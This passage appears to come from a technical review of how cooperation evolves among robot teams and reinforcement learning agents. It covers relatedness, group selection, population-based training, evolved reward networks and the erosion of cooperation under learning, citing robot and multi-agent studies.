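The earlier study, *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009), compared only the extremes of relatedness, but it also varied how the program chose parents. Each population had 100 teams of ten robots and evolved for 300 generations. The researchers ran 20 populations for each combination of team type, selection method and task.

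Teams consisted of either clones or unrelated robots. Under individual selection, the program favoured robots with high personal scores. Under team selection, it favoured teams with high total scores and picked parents at random from those teams.

The robots collected tokens in three tasks:

- **No cooperation needed.** The arena held six small tokens. One robot could push each of them and earned one point for doing so.
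- **Cooperation without a personal sacrifice.** The arena held four large tokens, which took at least two robots to move. Each gave one point to all ten team members, including those that had not helped.
- **Costly cooperation.** The arena held both kinds. A robot that helped with a large token earned no more than its idle teammates, and it gave up time in which it could have collected small tokens for itself.

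| Team | Parents chosen by | Small tokens only | Large tokens only | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, n0 = 1 | Individual score | Middle | Best | Best, favouring large tokens |
| Clones, n0 = 1 | Team score | Middle | Best | Best, favouring large tokens |
| Mixed, n0 = 10 | Individual score | Best | Lower | Lower, favouring small tokens |
| Mixed, n0 = 10 | Team score | Worst | Lower | Lower, favouring large tokens |

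Mixed teams with individual selection performed best on the first task partly because this setup tested ten times as many genomes. When the researchers tested equal numbers of genomes, clonal teams did equally well.

Selecting individuals rather than teams made no detectable difference to clones. All ten members of a team carried the same genome, so a member that outscored its teammates only helped to spread the genome they shared. The program also mutated each founding genome before cloning it, so a mutation that made robots free-ride affected the whole team, and the free-riders had no cooperative teammates to exploit.

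In mixed teams, individual selection favoured robots that left the large tokens to others. The researchers showed this in a further experiment by changing the scoring partway through. For 300 generations, each large token gave five points to each of the two robots that moved it, and the robots favoured large tokens. The researchers then gave every team member one point for each large token instead, which kept the total at ten points. By generation 500, the robots favoured small tokens and team scores had fallen. The robots still collected some large tokens, probably because their simple networks could not reliably tell the two kinds apart.

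Team selection prevented this kind of free-riding, since every member of a successful team had the same chance of becoming a parent. But it was slow to find good robots, because they often ended up in poor teams while poor robots ended up in good ones. In terms of the Price equation, team selection removed the loss within groups without making the covariance between groups large. With ten random founders per team, the variance between teams is only a tenth of what it is with one founder.

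Scoring teams differently might make selection among mixed groups more effective. *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution* (2025) describes 25 groups of four simple programs, in which offspring of the best group repeatedly replace the worst group. Median fitness was 149 when a group's score was that of its best member, compared with 48.5 when it was the sum of all four. This was probably because weaker members survived alongside a strong one, which preserved variety. The same scoring would also protect free-riders, so it is better suited to finding good solutions than to making every member contribute.

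Clones had a further advantage that had little to do with free-riding. In the task with only large tokens, they beat mixed teams even after the researchers evened out the number of genomes and rewarded only the robots that moved the tokens. Waibel and colleagues suggest this is because a clone has to coordinate with only one kind of partner, while a robot in a mixed team has to work with nine different partners that change every generation. They did not test this explanation separately.

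### Cooperation that takes several mutations

Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, describes the Lausanne robots as an abstract model of social animals in general, and argues that the abstraction does not reduce their value. Later simulations support the main result. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots paired with clones of themselves evolved to help often, while robots paired at random evolved to help less than expected by chance. This difference appeared in all ten pairs of simulations.

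Bernard, André and Bredeche (2016), in *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, found a much weaker effect when cooperation required coordination. Two robots hunted stationary prey. A hare was worth 50 points to the robot that caught it. A stag was worth 500 points to each robot if both were present at the capture, and nothing to a robot that caught it alone. Hunting stags together therefore earned both robots more points, and neither had to make a lasting sacrifice.

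The researchers first evolved populations that were good at hunting hares, then added stags. After 3,000 generations, clonal pairs hunted an appreciable number of stags in six of 30 populations. Unrelated pairs did so in one of 30, and stags were less than 30% of the catch in that population. When the researchers replaced the neural network with a single gene that determined whether a robot hunted hares or stags, all 30 populations switched to stags, even with unrelated partners.

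A robot gained nothing until its network made it both prefer stags and arrive at the same stag as its partner. The successful robots circled each other as they moved, which kept the partner in view. Cloning ensures that both robots carry any new mutation, but it does not supply the other mutations they need. By contrast, a single output controlled sharing in the 2011 food experiment, so altruism could evolve much more easily.

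A bottleneck may therefore be better at preserving cooperation than at producing a complicated form of it. The 20% success rate is not a general estimate, because the populations had only 20 robots and clonal pairs that started from random networks hunted mostly stags in 12 of 30 runs. Unrelated robots did better when prey were scarce, because they more often met at the same animal by accident. In a follow-up paper, *Indirect genetic effects allow escape from the inefficient equilibrium*, Bernard, Bredeche and André (2020) found that robots could escape the poorer strategy if they evolved to adjust their behaviour to one another.

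### What clonal teams lose

Clones should be at a disadvantage when a task rewards division of labour, but none of the Lausanne tasks did. Suppose two agents each divide one unit of effort between two jobs. The result of each job depends on the larger effort put into it, and the team's reward is the worse of the two results. If both agents must behave identically, they can earn at most 0.5, by splitting their effort evenly, whereas they earn 1 if each specialises in a different job. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) derives general conditions under which such differences in behaviour increase the reward. Specialists gain most when one committed agent can do a job well and the team needs every job done.

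In *SwarmCoDe*, Wilhelm and Hughes (2026) let an evolutionary program choose how many designs to use in a swarm of 20 simulated robots that collected packages. When every package needed the same gripping tool, the best swarms had one design in all ten runs. They had two designs when packages needed two different tools, and an average of 4.8 when differences in weight and distance created four roles. When each extra design cost money, smaller budgets led to fewer designs. A single-founder team would therefore have been enough for the simplest task but not for the others, unless the robots could change their own tools.

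Specialists also have to work well together. *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems* (Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of identical generalists with pairs in which one robot dropped objects down a slope and the other carried them to a nest. The generalists delivered more, because poor performance by either specialist held back the whole pair. This is a fairly weak test of specialisation, because the researchers evolved each behaviour only three times, the specialists never evolved together, and the generalists had twice as much simulated practice time as the two specialists combined.

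Robots with the same genome can behave differently, because each can respond to its own position or to what its partner is doing. Tuci and Trianni (2014), in *On the evolution of homogeneous two-robot teams*, found that clonal teams did better than mixed ones at evolving a controller that let two robots take different roles. This contradicted an earlier comparison that favoured mixed teams, and Tuci and Trianni concluded that details of the task mattered more than relatedness.

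A genome can also encode several roles, much as the cells of one body share genes but do different work. In *Emergence of specialized Collective Behaviors in Evolving Heterogeneous Swarms*, van Diggelen, De Carlo and colleagues (2024) gave each swarm of 20 robots one genome that encoded two controllers, each used by ten robots. The robots had to find the brightest part of an arena, although no robot could sense the light's direction on its own. Selection was based only on the whole swarm's performance, yet the two halves evolved different behaviours. Together they performed more robustly than a swarm using either behaviour alone. Each swarm has a single founder, so neither half can spread by outcompeting the other, but the designer must choose the number of controllers in advance.

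## Reinforcement learning agents that inherit a reward function

Each Lausanne robot kept the same network for life, so only mutation and copying could change how a population behaved. A reinforcement learning agent also adjusts its policy between rounds of copying, towards actions that earned it more reward. Selection can favour cooperation over many rounds only if some of the tendency to cooperate survives this learning.

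In 2018, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried one solution, letting agents inherit part of their reward function. Each agent then learned to pursue a goal that selection had shaped. The method extended population-based training (PBT), which normally gives cooperative teams no advantage.

### How population-based training works

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced PBT as a way to choose hyperparameters, the settings that control how a network learns, such as how far it adjusts after each batch of experience. In their reinforcement learning experiments, training followed these steps:

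1. The program creates 10 to 80 agents with random networks and random hyperparameters.
2. Each agent trains separately for one to ten million steps.
3. The program scores each agent by its average reward over its last ten episodes, where an episode is one play of the game.
4. If an agent ranks in the bottom 20%, the program overwrites it with a copy of a random agent from the top 20%.
5. The program multiplies each of the copy's hyperparameters by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random.
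6. Training resumes, and the cycle repeats.

The copy inherits the stronger agent's network weights, and therefore everything that agent has learned. This means PBT can spread a behaviour that one agent has only just discovered, whether cooperation or free-riding. Bacteria in the earlier experiments, by contrast, passed on their genes but no skills acquired during life.

The method raised the agents' average score on 15 levels of a 3D game from 93% to 106% of human performance. Copying both weights and hyperparameters worked better than copying either alone. Populations of ten or fewer gave less reliable results because the agents became too similar.

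Even larger populations eventually lost most of their variety. Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two experiments, and in both, every final agent descended from a single initial agent. This resembles a bottleneck but doesn't promote cooperation, because PBT gradually makes the whole population alike, whereas a microbial bottleneck makes the members of each group alike while the groups differ from one another.

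### Copying intervals and restarts

The time between copyings strongly affects PBT even when agents never interact. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* compares populations of 32 agents that learned to control simulated bodies. The table gives the best agent's score on a walking task.

| Method | After 50 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| No copying | 3,309 | 7,005 |
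| PBT, copying every million steps | 3,822 | 3,870 |
| PBT with four different intervals | 3,852 | 9,545 |

Frequent copying helped at first, but the population then almost stopped improving, partly because PBT favoured hyperparameters that brought quick gains, such as those producing small adjustments that refine an existing solution but rarely lead to a new one. Repeated cloning also removed agents that might have done better later. On some tasks, PBT fell behind independent agents even when every agent had the same fixed hyperparameters, so cloning alone could cause the problem.

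The version with four intervals divided the agents into subpopulations of eight, which copied their best members every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. A better agent from one subpopulation could also replace a fairly weak one in another. This replacement resembles migration between microbial groups, except that no agent's reward depended on its neighbours, so none could free-ride.

*Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, which its authors presented at a 2026 conference, changes the interval during training. It uses eight agents and starts by copying after every 1% of the training budget. The program restarts the population if the smoothed best score fails to rise for three intervals in a row, or if it has risen by less than one standard deviation over the last 15. At a restart, the program

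- replaces all but the best agents with copies of the best
- gives half of the population new random weights
- multiplies the other half's weights by 0.2 and adds random weights multiplied by 0.1
- chooses new hyperparameters, half of them at random
- doubles the interval between copyings.

This happens only a few times in a training run. It is meant to help the agents escape a solution that further training can only refine, while keeping some of what they have learned. In tests on four tasks, performance dropped substantially when the researchers kept the old weights unchanged or replaced them all with random ones. Keeping the interval between restarts constant also hurt performance. Short intervals brought quick early gains, and longer ones let the program evaluate agents on lasting performance. An earlier method from 2022 also used restarts, after progress stalled or a fixed number of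 steps had passed, but it trained the new networks to imitate the old ones and did not lengthen the interval.

Like a bottleneck, a restart narrows the population to descendants of a few agents. But it then scrambles what they inherited, so it would damage learned cooperation as readily as learned free-riding. The experiments used image classification and the control of single bodies, tasks in which cooperation could not arise.

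### Why ordinary PBT gives cooperative teams no advantage

In the version of PBT that *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* analyses, the chance that the program picks agent i to copy is

exp(F_i) / sum of exp(F_j) over all agents

where F is an agent's own score. Each copy replaces an existing agent, so the total never changes. With many agents, the process approaches a standard equation for selection and mutation in one large population. The equation contains no groups, and so no covariance between a group's share of cooperators and its output.

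A fixed total does not by itself rule out group selection. Chuang and colleagues refilled the same 288 wells in every round, but the wells with the most growth supplied more of the cells. In PBT, a productive team can gain in the same way only if the designer allows more of the copies to come from its members.

Suppose ten agents play a public goods game in two teams of five. Each cooperator gives up 1 point to produce 3 points, which the five members of its team split equally. Team A has four cooperators and team B has one.

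| | Each cooperator's score | Each free-rider's score | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 1.4 | 2.4 | 8 |
| Team B | −0.4 | 0.6 | 2 |

The program now replaces two of the ten agents with copies of two others. The result depends on how it scores them.

| Scoring | Copies made | Cooperators out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Individual scores, averaged over many random teams | Two free-riders replace two cooperators | 5 → 3 |
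| Individual scores, teams stay together | One of each type replaces one of each type | 5 → 5 |
| Team totals, teams stay together | Random members of A replace random members of B | 5 → 6.2 on average |

When the program reshuffles the teams many times before scoring, every agent plays with a similar mix of teammates. Free-riders then average 1.33 points and cooperators 0.67, so every free-rider ranks above every cooperator. Ordinary PBT produces this ranking in games with randomly chosen partners. Keeping the teams together restores some of the group effect, and scoring whole teams restores more.

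### Evolving a reward function

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) tested PBT in two games where five players collect apples on a grid. Each apple is worth one point, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps.

In Cleanup, waste builds up in a body of water away from the apple field. The dirtier the water, the more slowly apples grow, and above a certain level of waste they stop growing. Cleaning earns no reward and takes a player away from the apples. Each episode starts with no apples, so someone has to clean before anyone can score.

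In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and never grow back once an area is bare. A player gains by picking quickly, but if everyone does so, the apples run out. In both games, a player can also give up one point to fine another player 50.

Researchers still use these games. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes Cleanup and a version of Harvest as standard benchmarks, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses both to test agents with preferences for altruism and fairness.

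Wang and colleagues trained 50 policies, drawing five at a time for each of 500 games running in parallel. Each agent learned from

total reward = game reward + u(recent rewards of all five players)

The function u was a neural network with two hidden units and, by the dimensions given, 14 adjustable numbers. It could make an agent treat another player's apples as a reward or as a penalty. These numbers changed only through copying and mutation, never through learning, so they acted as genes. The much larger policy network learned during play and passed its weights to copies, as in ordinary PBT.

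Selection was based only on the game reward, which was apples minus the cost of fines. A reward function that added points therefore improved an agent's score only if it led to behaviour that brought in more apples.

The researchers compared two ways of choosing which agents played together. Random matching drew players from the whole population, while matching by cooperativeness grouped agents with similar cooperativeness ranks. In Cleanup, an agent ranked higher if it had spent more of its last episode cleaning. In Harvest, it ranked higher if it had earned less than the other players, so an agent that was bad at finding apples would also have counted as cooperative.

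| Matching | Reward network | Total reward of the five players |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Near 0 in Cleanup, about 400 in Harvest |
| Random | Each agent has its own | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| By cooperativeness | None | No better than random matching |
| By cooperativeness | Each agent has its own | Very high in both games |
| Random | All five players share one | About as high in both games |

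A total of 400 in Harvest is what the players earn if all of them pick apples as fast as they can.

Matching by cooperativeness failed without an inherited reward function, even though it gave cooperative agents better partners. This was probably because an agent that cleaned in one episode met other cleaners only in the next, and the learning algorithm counted only rewards within an episode. Copying could have favoured cleaners, because scores covered many episodes, but the agents probably learned to stop cleaning before copying had much effect. With an inherited reward function, an agent that valued other players' apples kept valuing them however long it trained.

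Inheritance alone was not enough for cooperation either. With random matching, agents that each had their own reward network evolved mostly selfish ones, as expected from the ten-agent example.

For the shared version, Wang and colleagues kept the reward networks in a separate population. For each game, the program drew five policies and one reward network, which all five players used. It scored each policy by that player's own game reward, and the reward network by the total for all five. These agents did about as well as earlier agents with a hand-designed dislike of inequality. They did so with random partners, so the program did not have to measure how cooperative each agent was.

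In Harvest, agents with a shared network also earned similar amounts and fined one another less than agents with individual networks. In Cleanup, one of the two hidden units had almost no influence by the end of training, and Wang and colleagues suggest it was enough for agents to find others' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both units had large effects in opposite directions, perhaps because agents also had to respond when others picked too much.

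These results came from networks that received each player's recent rewards. Shared networks that received players' expected future rewards instead still beat ordinary PBT, but they were less stable and generally did worse than those given recent rewards. A network that uses expected rewards is of little use until the agents have learned to predict them well.

The differences between the methods are large, but the published error bars show variation among agents in a population. Those agents share ancestors and partners, so the error bars give little information about how much a second training run would differ. The agents also had perfect information about one another's rewards, which they would rarely have outside a simulation.

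### Where the bottleneck is

The shared reward networks went through the tightest possible bottleneck in every episode. The table compares this with the engineered *E. coli* and with ordinary PBT on tasks that agents perform alone.

| | *E. coli* experiment | Ordinary PBT | Shared reward networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited trait | Making the shared molecule | Policy weights and hyperparameters | The reward network |
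| Group | The cells in one well | None | Five players in one episode |
| Bottleneck size, n0 | Two to three cells | None | One reward network, but five policies |
| Regrouping time, T | Growth between poolings | No regrouping, but copying every 1 to 10 million steps | 1,000 steps, with at least 4 million before selection |
| Group output | Number of cells | None | Total reward of the five players |
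| Effect of output | Larger wells supply more founders | None | Networks with higher totals spread |

With n0 = 1, all five players have the same reward function, so none can exploit a teammate whose reward function is more generous. The shared networks therefore resemble the clonal robot teams, for which selecting individuals or teams made no detectable difference. The same may be true here, because the group's total is the sum of what the carriers of one reward network earned.

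Wang and colleagues did not test network sharing and group scoring separately. They could have done so by scoring a shared network on one player's reward, or by giving five players different networks and scoring all five on the group's total. With five different networks, the variance between groups would be only about a fifth as large, so selection would probably be much weaker. The experiment therefore shows that sharing and group scoring work together, but not how much each contributes.

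Each group had five policies, and the program still copied those that earned the most for themselves. This should have favoured free-riding, but every policy also kept learning from a reward that included the shared network's contribution. Learning often erodes cooperation within a group, but here the inherited reward function could make it increase cooperation instead.

A microbial group stays together until selection takes place, so a single T describes both the group's lifetime and the wait for selection. In this experiment, groups broke up after 1,000 steps, but the program waited for a burn-in period of 4 million agent steps before it copied or replaced anything. If those are an agent's own steps, that is 4,000 episodes. The researchers examined the evolved networks after 150 million training steps, which allowed time for at most about 37 such periods.

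The program also averaged scores slowly. After each episode it calculated

new score = 0.999 × old score + 0.001 × latest result

An episode's influence on the score halves after about 700 more episodes. By the end of the burn-in, about 98% of the score comes from actual results and the rest from its starting value. This was meant to judge each network accurately, since a single episode depends heavily on luck.

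Slow averaging has opposite effects on individual and shared reward networks. Suppose each agent has its own network and half of the agents are cooperative. The share of cooperators among an agent's four teammates typically varies by about 25 percentage points in a single episode, but by only about half a point in the slowly averaged score. Averaging therefore removes nearly all the difference between groups that random matching creates. With a shared network, all five players carry the same reward function even as partners change, so averaging removes chance variation but keeps the difference that selection can act on.

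The groups always had five players, so they did not grow. Cooperation failed in Hamilton's one-generation groups because they lacked growth. Here, all five players had the same reward network, which made them alike, as several generations of growth do for bacteria in a group.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a standard case of group selection, because the policies keep switching between reward networks. A policy that has learned under a generous network may also behave generously when it next plays under a selfish one, which gives the selfish network some of the credit. But each policy received its latest added reward as an input, so it could have adjusted its behaviour to the network it had in that episode. Wang and colleagues do not report how much the policies did this, which would affect how strongly selection could distinguish between reward networks.

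### Other ways to make group output count

A team's size can also be tied to its success without copying. *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that live on separate "islands" and belong to several "species", each with a single policy shared by all its members. If a species earns a high average reward on an island, the program sends more of its members there in later episodes. Crowding then lowers rewards and pushes the agents to find new strategies.

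This resembles the growth of productive microbial groups, but each species keeps the same total number of members. A cooperative species can move to islands where it does well but can never become more common than a selfish one. The method was meant to encourage exploration and division of labour. It lacks the step in which larger groups supply more of the next generation.

*Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (2026) includes that step. All the simulated creatures in a group share one set of controller settings. The program scores each group by the resources it gains and how well its members survive, then uses those scores to choose settings for the next generation. As with Wang's shared networks, each group's settings come from a single founder.

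*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) lists replacing weak agents with copies of strong ones among its examples of multilevel selection. That is reasonable if the levels are learning within an agent and competition between agents. It does not mean that population-based training (PBT) selects between teams, the level that matters for free-riding.

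### Rewards based on genetic similarity

A designer can also put relatedness directly into the reward. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argued that most multi-agent work assumes full cooperation inside a team and none outside it, whereas evolution produces different degrees of cooperation between relatives.

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each agent a string of artificial genes. If h is the fraction of genes that two agents share, each agent learns from

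own payoff + h × partner's payoff

Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, so it increases this reward whenever hb > c. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with h in place of relatedness R.

In one experiment, each of 64 agents carried a different combination of six two-valued genes. The agents could recognise one another but not see one another's genes. Each agent kept separate estimates, for each partner, of how much reward cooperating and defecting had brought. The agents learned to cooperate with partners whose h was above c/b and to defect against the rest. Without the added term, all of them defected.

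In another experiment, agents could not recognise their partners and had to treat them all alike. The researchers placed them in eight communities of eight, with identical genes inside each community. Cooperation was more common when agents had fewer links to other communities, so keeping relatives together promoted cooperation even when agents could not recognise them.

The agreement with Hamilton's rule is weaker evidence here than it was for the Lausanne robots. Altruism spread among those robots through selection alone, whereas the designers of these agents wrote the value of relatives into the reward. The experiment therefore mainly confirms that the agents learned to maximise that reward.

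h also differs from R, which counts only similarity above the population's average. Two random agents with six two-valued genes share about half of them, so h is about 0.5 where R would be zero. If b is 3 and c is 1, the agents learn to help a random partner, although selection would not favour that help. Subtracting the population's average similarity from h would bring the reward closer to Hamilton's rule.

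In this design, a bottleneck could affect cooperation without selection. Filling a team with copies of one or two agents would raise h within the team, and its members would immediately start learning to help one another. But Rosseau and colleagues kept the genes fixed and left evolving populations to future work.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies n0 or T the way the microbial experiments do. Two searches of a large preprint archive found no experiment that varies the size or frequency of bottlenecks in a population of learning agents, though one may exist elsewhere.

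Mintz and Fu (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, came closest. Their agents learned to play a public goods game while the program replaced each of them with probability r at every step, so an agent learned for an average of 1/r steps. Agents with higher average payoffs were more likely to supply the replacements. Faster replacement either increased contributions or left them unchanged, depending on how much the agents experimented with different actions. Changing r shifts the balance between learning and copying, as changing T would, but all the agents belonged to one group, so there were no teams to found and no differences between teams for selection to act on.

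Several other studies vary the total number of learners:

- *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* compares populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. As the benefit of cooperating increases relative to its cost, larger populations switch more sharply from defection to cooperation.
- *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) reports similar convergence to cooperation in populations of 5 to 30.
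- *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that more random exploration reduces cooperation by similar amounts on grids of three different sizes.

Keeping one population permanently small creates no differences between groups, so a small population is not the same as a bottleneck. In the shared-policy study, one network controls every agent, so adding agents does not add new policies.

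A direct test would have to vary n0 and T in separately trained teams, and let each team's output determine how many copies it supplies to the next round. All the teams would have to regroup at the same time, whereas agents in standard PBT copy one another at different times. The test would also need comparison runs without copying, to separate the effect of selection from what the agents learn anyway. With 50 agents in teams of five, there would be only ten teams, so one lucky team could supply much of the next round. Each combination of n0 and T would therefore need many independent runs.

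## Learners that change behaviour without being copied

The shared reward networks in the previous section changed only when the program copied and mutated them, so learning could not alter them. Most reinforcement learning agents have no part that is protected from learning in this way.

In one-off games, learning destroys cooperation much as natural selection does, but a bottleneck has little effect because the change happens within every agent at once. Learning can also create cooperation without a bottleneck when games are repeated.

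### The selection equation inside one agent

Under a simple rule called Cross learning, an agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done, in proportion to the reward r that followed. The probability x that the agent contributes to a public good rises by αr(1 − x) after it contributes and falls by αrx after it does not, where the learning rate α sets the size of the steps.

The agent contributes a share x of the time, so the average change in x per round is

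α x(1 − x) × (average reward for contributing − average reward for free-riding)

In a one-off public goods game, the difference in brackets is −c, where c is what a contributor loses after getting back its own share of the benefit. For small steps, this gives

dx/dt = −αc x(1 − x)

Apart from the factor α, this is the first section's equation for cooperators in a fully mixed population. The variable x is now how often one agent cooperates, rather than the share of individuals that cooperate.

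The economists Börgers and Sarin proved the general result in 1997. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) restates it for two players. As α approaches zero, Cross learning follows the replicator equation, the standard equation for natural selection between competing types. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) describes several other learning rules that lead to the same equation. The survey *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) stresses that the limit concerns the learning rate, not the population size, so the equation can describe a single agent.

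*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar equation for actor–critic learning, in which one part of the agent estimates the value of each action and another adjusts the policy. The equation treats the agent as a population and its possible actions as the competing types. It has a selection term and an exploration term, which works like mutation because it keeps rarely used actions from disappearing.

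### How quickly a cooperative team can unlearn cooperation

If every agent in a team contributes 95% of the time, the odds of contributing are 19 to 1, and the equation multiplies those odds by e^(−αcT) over a time T.

| αcT | Contribution rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 11% |

In the public goods game from the previous section, each contributor gave up 1 point to produce 3, which five players shared. The contributor got back 0.6 points and so lost 0.4, which is the value of c. If α is 0.01, the team's rate of cooperation falls to 87% after 250 rounds and to 11% after 1,250.

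A team in which x is exactly 1 would stay that way, like a colony of pure cooperators, because an agent that never free-rides cannot discover that free-riding brings a higher reward. But learning algorithms normally make agents try other actions now and then, so cooperation can start to erode immediately, even without a mutant or migrant.

Free-riding is also distributed differently. In a colony with 95% cooperators, the other 5% are separate cells, so a small enough sample may include none of them. In the team of learners, every agent free-rides 5% of the time, so whichever agent founds the next team will bring that tendency with it.

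The speed of the erosion depends on the learning rule. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, analysed a common method, softmax policy gradient, in which the factor x(1 − x) appears squared:

dx/dt = −2αc x²(1 − x)²

An agent that almost always contributes rarely tries free-riding, and its policy changes little when it does. If it starts out contributing 95% of the time, it would still contribute about 91% of the time at αcT = 5 and would fall to 50% only at about αcT = 12. The values of α are not strictly comparable between the two rules, but a strongly cooperative agent of this kind clearly has more time before its cooperation collapses.

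### Consequences for founding and regrouping

The following consequences are inferred from the model, not from experiments, and they apply to games in which contributing does not change what the other players do later.

The group-fixation mechanism would give little protection, because it needs a long T, and that gives learners in the cooperative teams time to become free-riders too. Even if copies of one cooperative agent fill a team, they can all learn to free-ride.

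T must therefore be short compared with 1/(αc), the time in which the odds of contributing fall by a factor of about 2.7. It must also be long enough to show which teams are more productive. In the five-player game, a team that contributes 95% of the time earns 9.5 points per round, and one that contributes 75% of the time earns 7.5. Suppose luck typically shifts each team's total by about 20 points per round. The program would then need about 1,800 rounds to make the difference between the teams three times as large as its standard error. With α = 0.01, the better team's contribution rate would have fallen to about 1% by then.

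In that case, no value of T is suitable. Lowering α to 0.0005 would keep contributions at about 93% over the same period, but the agents would also learn everything else more slowly. It may be better to switch learning off while the program scores the teams. A developer can freeze a policy and test it for as long as necessary, whereas bacteria keep evolving while an experimenter measures them.

What the program copies matters as much as when it copies. If αcT is 1 in each cycle and new teams inherit the latest weights, contributions fall from 95% to 87%, 72%, 49%, 26% and 11% over five cycles. To cancel this decline, selection between teams would have to multiply the odds of contributing by about 2.7 per cycle. The ratio of cooperators to free-riders rose about that fast in the *E. coli* experiment, but its wells ranged from no cooperators to all cooperators. If all the teams had drifted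 down to about 87%, selection would have much less variation between them to act on.

Restarting each team from its earlier weights reverses the decline in contributions. They would fall from 95% to 87% in each cycle and then return to 95%, averaging about 92%. The program could still use the scores to decide which starting weights to copy, much as the Lausanne robots passed on their original genomes, whereas ordinary population-based training (PBT) copies the latest weights. However, restarting also erases any useful skills the team has learned since.

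All this follows from rewarding each agent for its own score. If the agents in the example learned from the team's total, each contribution would raise their reward by 2 points instead of lowering it by 0.4, and learning would increase cooperation. But the effect of each agent's actions on the reward would be harder to identify.

### Repeated games and reciprocity

The erosion equation no longer applies if contributing makes others contribute later. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* shows how this changes the incentive. Two agents repeatedly choose whether to give up c so that the other gains b. Each has one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another after its partner defected. The difference between the two, r, measures how strongly the agent reciprocates.

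If an agent cooperates slightly more often, it pays c for each extra act of cooperation and gets back br, because its partner responds by cooperating r times as much. Cooperating more therefore pays when

br > c

where r is the partner's reciprocity. This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with reciprocity in place of relatedness. An agent that always defects and one that always cooperates both have r = 0, so neither gives a selfish partner any reason to cooperate. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, has r = 1.

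Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, found that two agents can learn such conditional behaviour from scratch. They used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate of the long-run reward from each action. With b = 5 and c = 1, agents that started as defectors learned "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. In theory, this strategy is stable when the discount factor, the weight an agent gives the next round's reward relative to the current one, is above c/(b − c), which is 0.25 here. The simulations used 0.999.

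### More partners, more cooperation

Two learners that always play each other do not reliably learn to cooperate. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) simulated 1,000 agents in isolated groups of equal size. At each learning step, agents in the same group paired up at random and played a prisoner's dilemma for about 10,000 rounds. Each agent earned 3 points per round when both cooperated and 1 when both defected. Each agent then adjusted its strategy in the direction that would have raised its own score against that partner.

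In groups of two, where each agent always had the same partner, the average payoff ended only slightly above 1. When all 1,000 agents belonged to one group, the average payoff fell and then climbed to 3, the level of full cooperation, even though every agent was selfish. Groups only slightly larger than two did not necessarily reach this level. The large group also did better in a version where players earned most by taking turns exploiting each other, so the agents were not simply drifting towards constant cooperation.

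This is the opposite of the bacterial result, in which small isolated groups helped cooperators. But McAvoy and colleagues varied how many agents could meet, not how many different agents founded each group. A group of 1,000 copies of one agent has n0 = 1, but each agent has many possible partners. Because those partners would all start alike, the group might learn no better than an isolated pair.

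Learners also cooperate better when each game has fewer players. Geng and colleagues analysed a public goods game in which defectors could push the environment into a poorer state, and it recovered only if everyone cooperated. With their settings, full cooperation was stable in games of up to four players. In larger games, each agent had too little influence on what happened next. Learners may therefore cooperate best when they have many possible partners but play with only a few at a time.

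In *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games*, Merrill and McAvoy (2025) extended the comparison to four games. They trained 50 selfish agents, either in permanent pairs or with a new random partner after each repeated game. An agent's choice could depend on what both players did in the previous round. They averaged the results over ten runs.

| Game | Permanent pairs | Random partners |
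|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Defection | Cooperation |
| Collecting coins that may belong to the other player | Low rewards | High rewards |
| Giving a small or large benefit | Defection | The small benefit, which is best for the group |
| Prisoner's dilemma in which defection can damage the environment | Cooperation about two thirds of the time | Full cooperation |

Random matching still worked better when the agents did not know exactly how their payoffs depended on their strategies and had to estimate this from 250 rounds of play, although learning took longer. In a separate test with populations of 2 to 50 agents, the smallest populations usually defected, while those of about ten or more consistently learned to cooperate.

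Agents also needed varied starting strategies. Populations of 50 agents controlled by neural networks reliably cooperated if many of them started with a probability of cooperating near 0 or 1 in a given situation. They often failed to cooperate if the starting probabilities were spread evenly. Small changes in a network's weights could alter its behaviour unpredictably and quickly erase the initial variety. But when agents stored their probabilities in a simple table, the most extreme starting strategies gave the worst results, because agents that were almost certain to choose one action barely responded to their payoffs.

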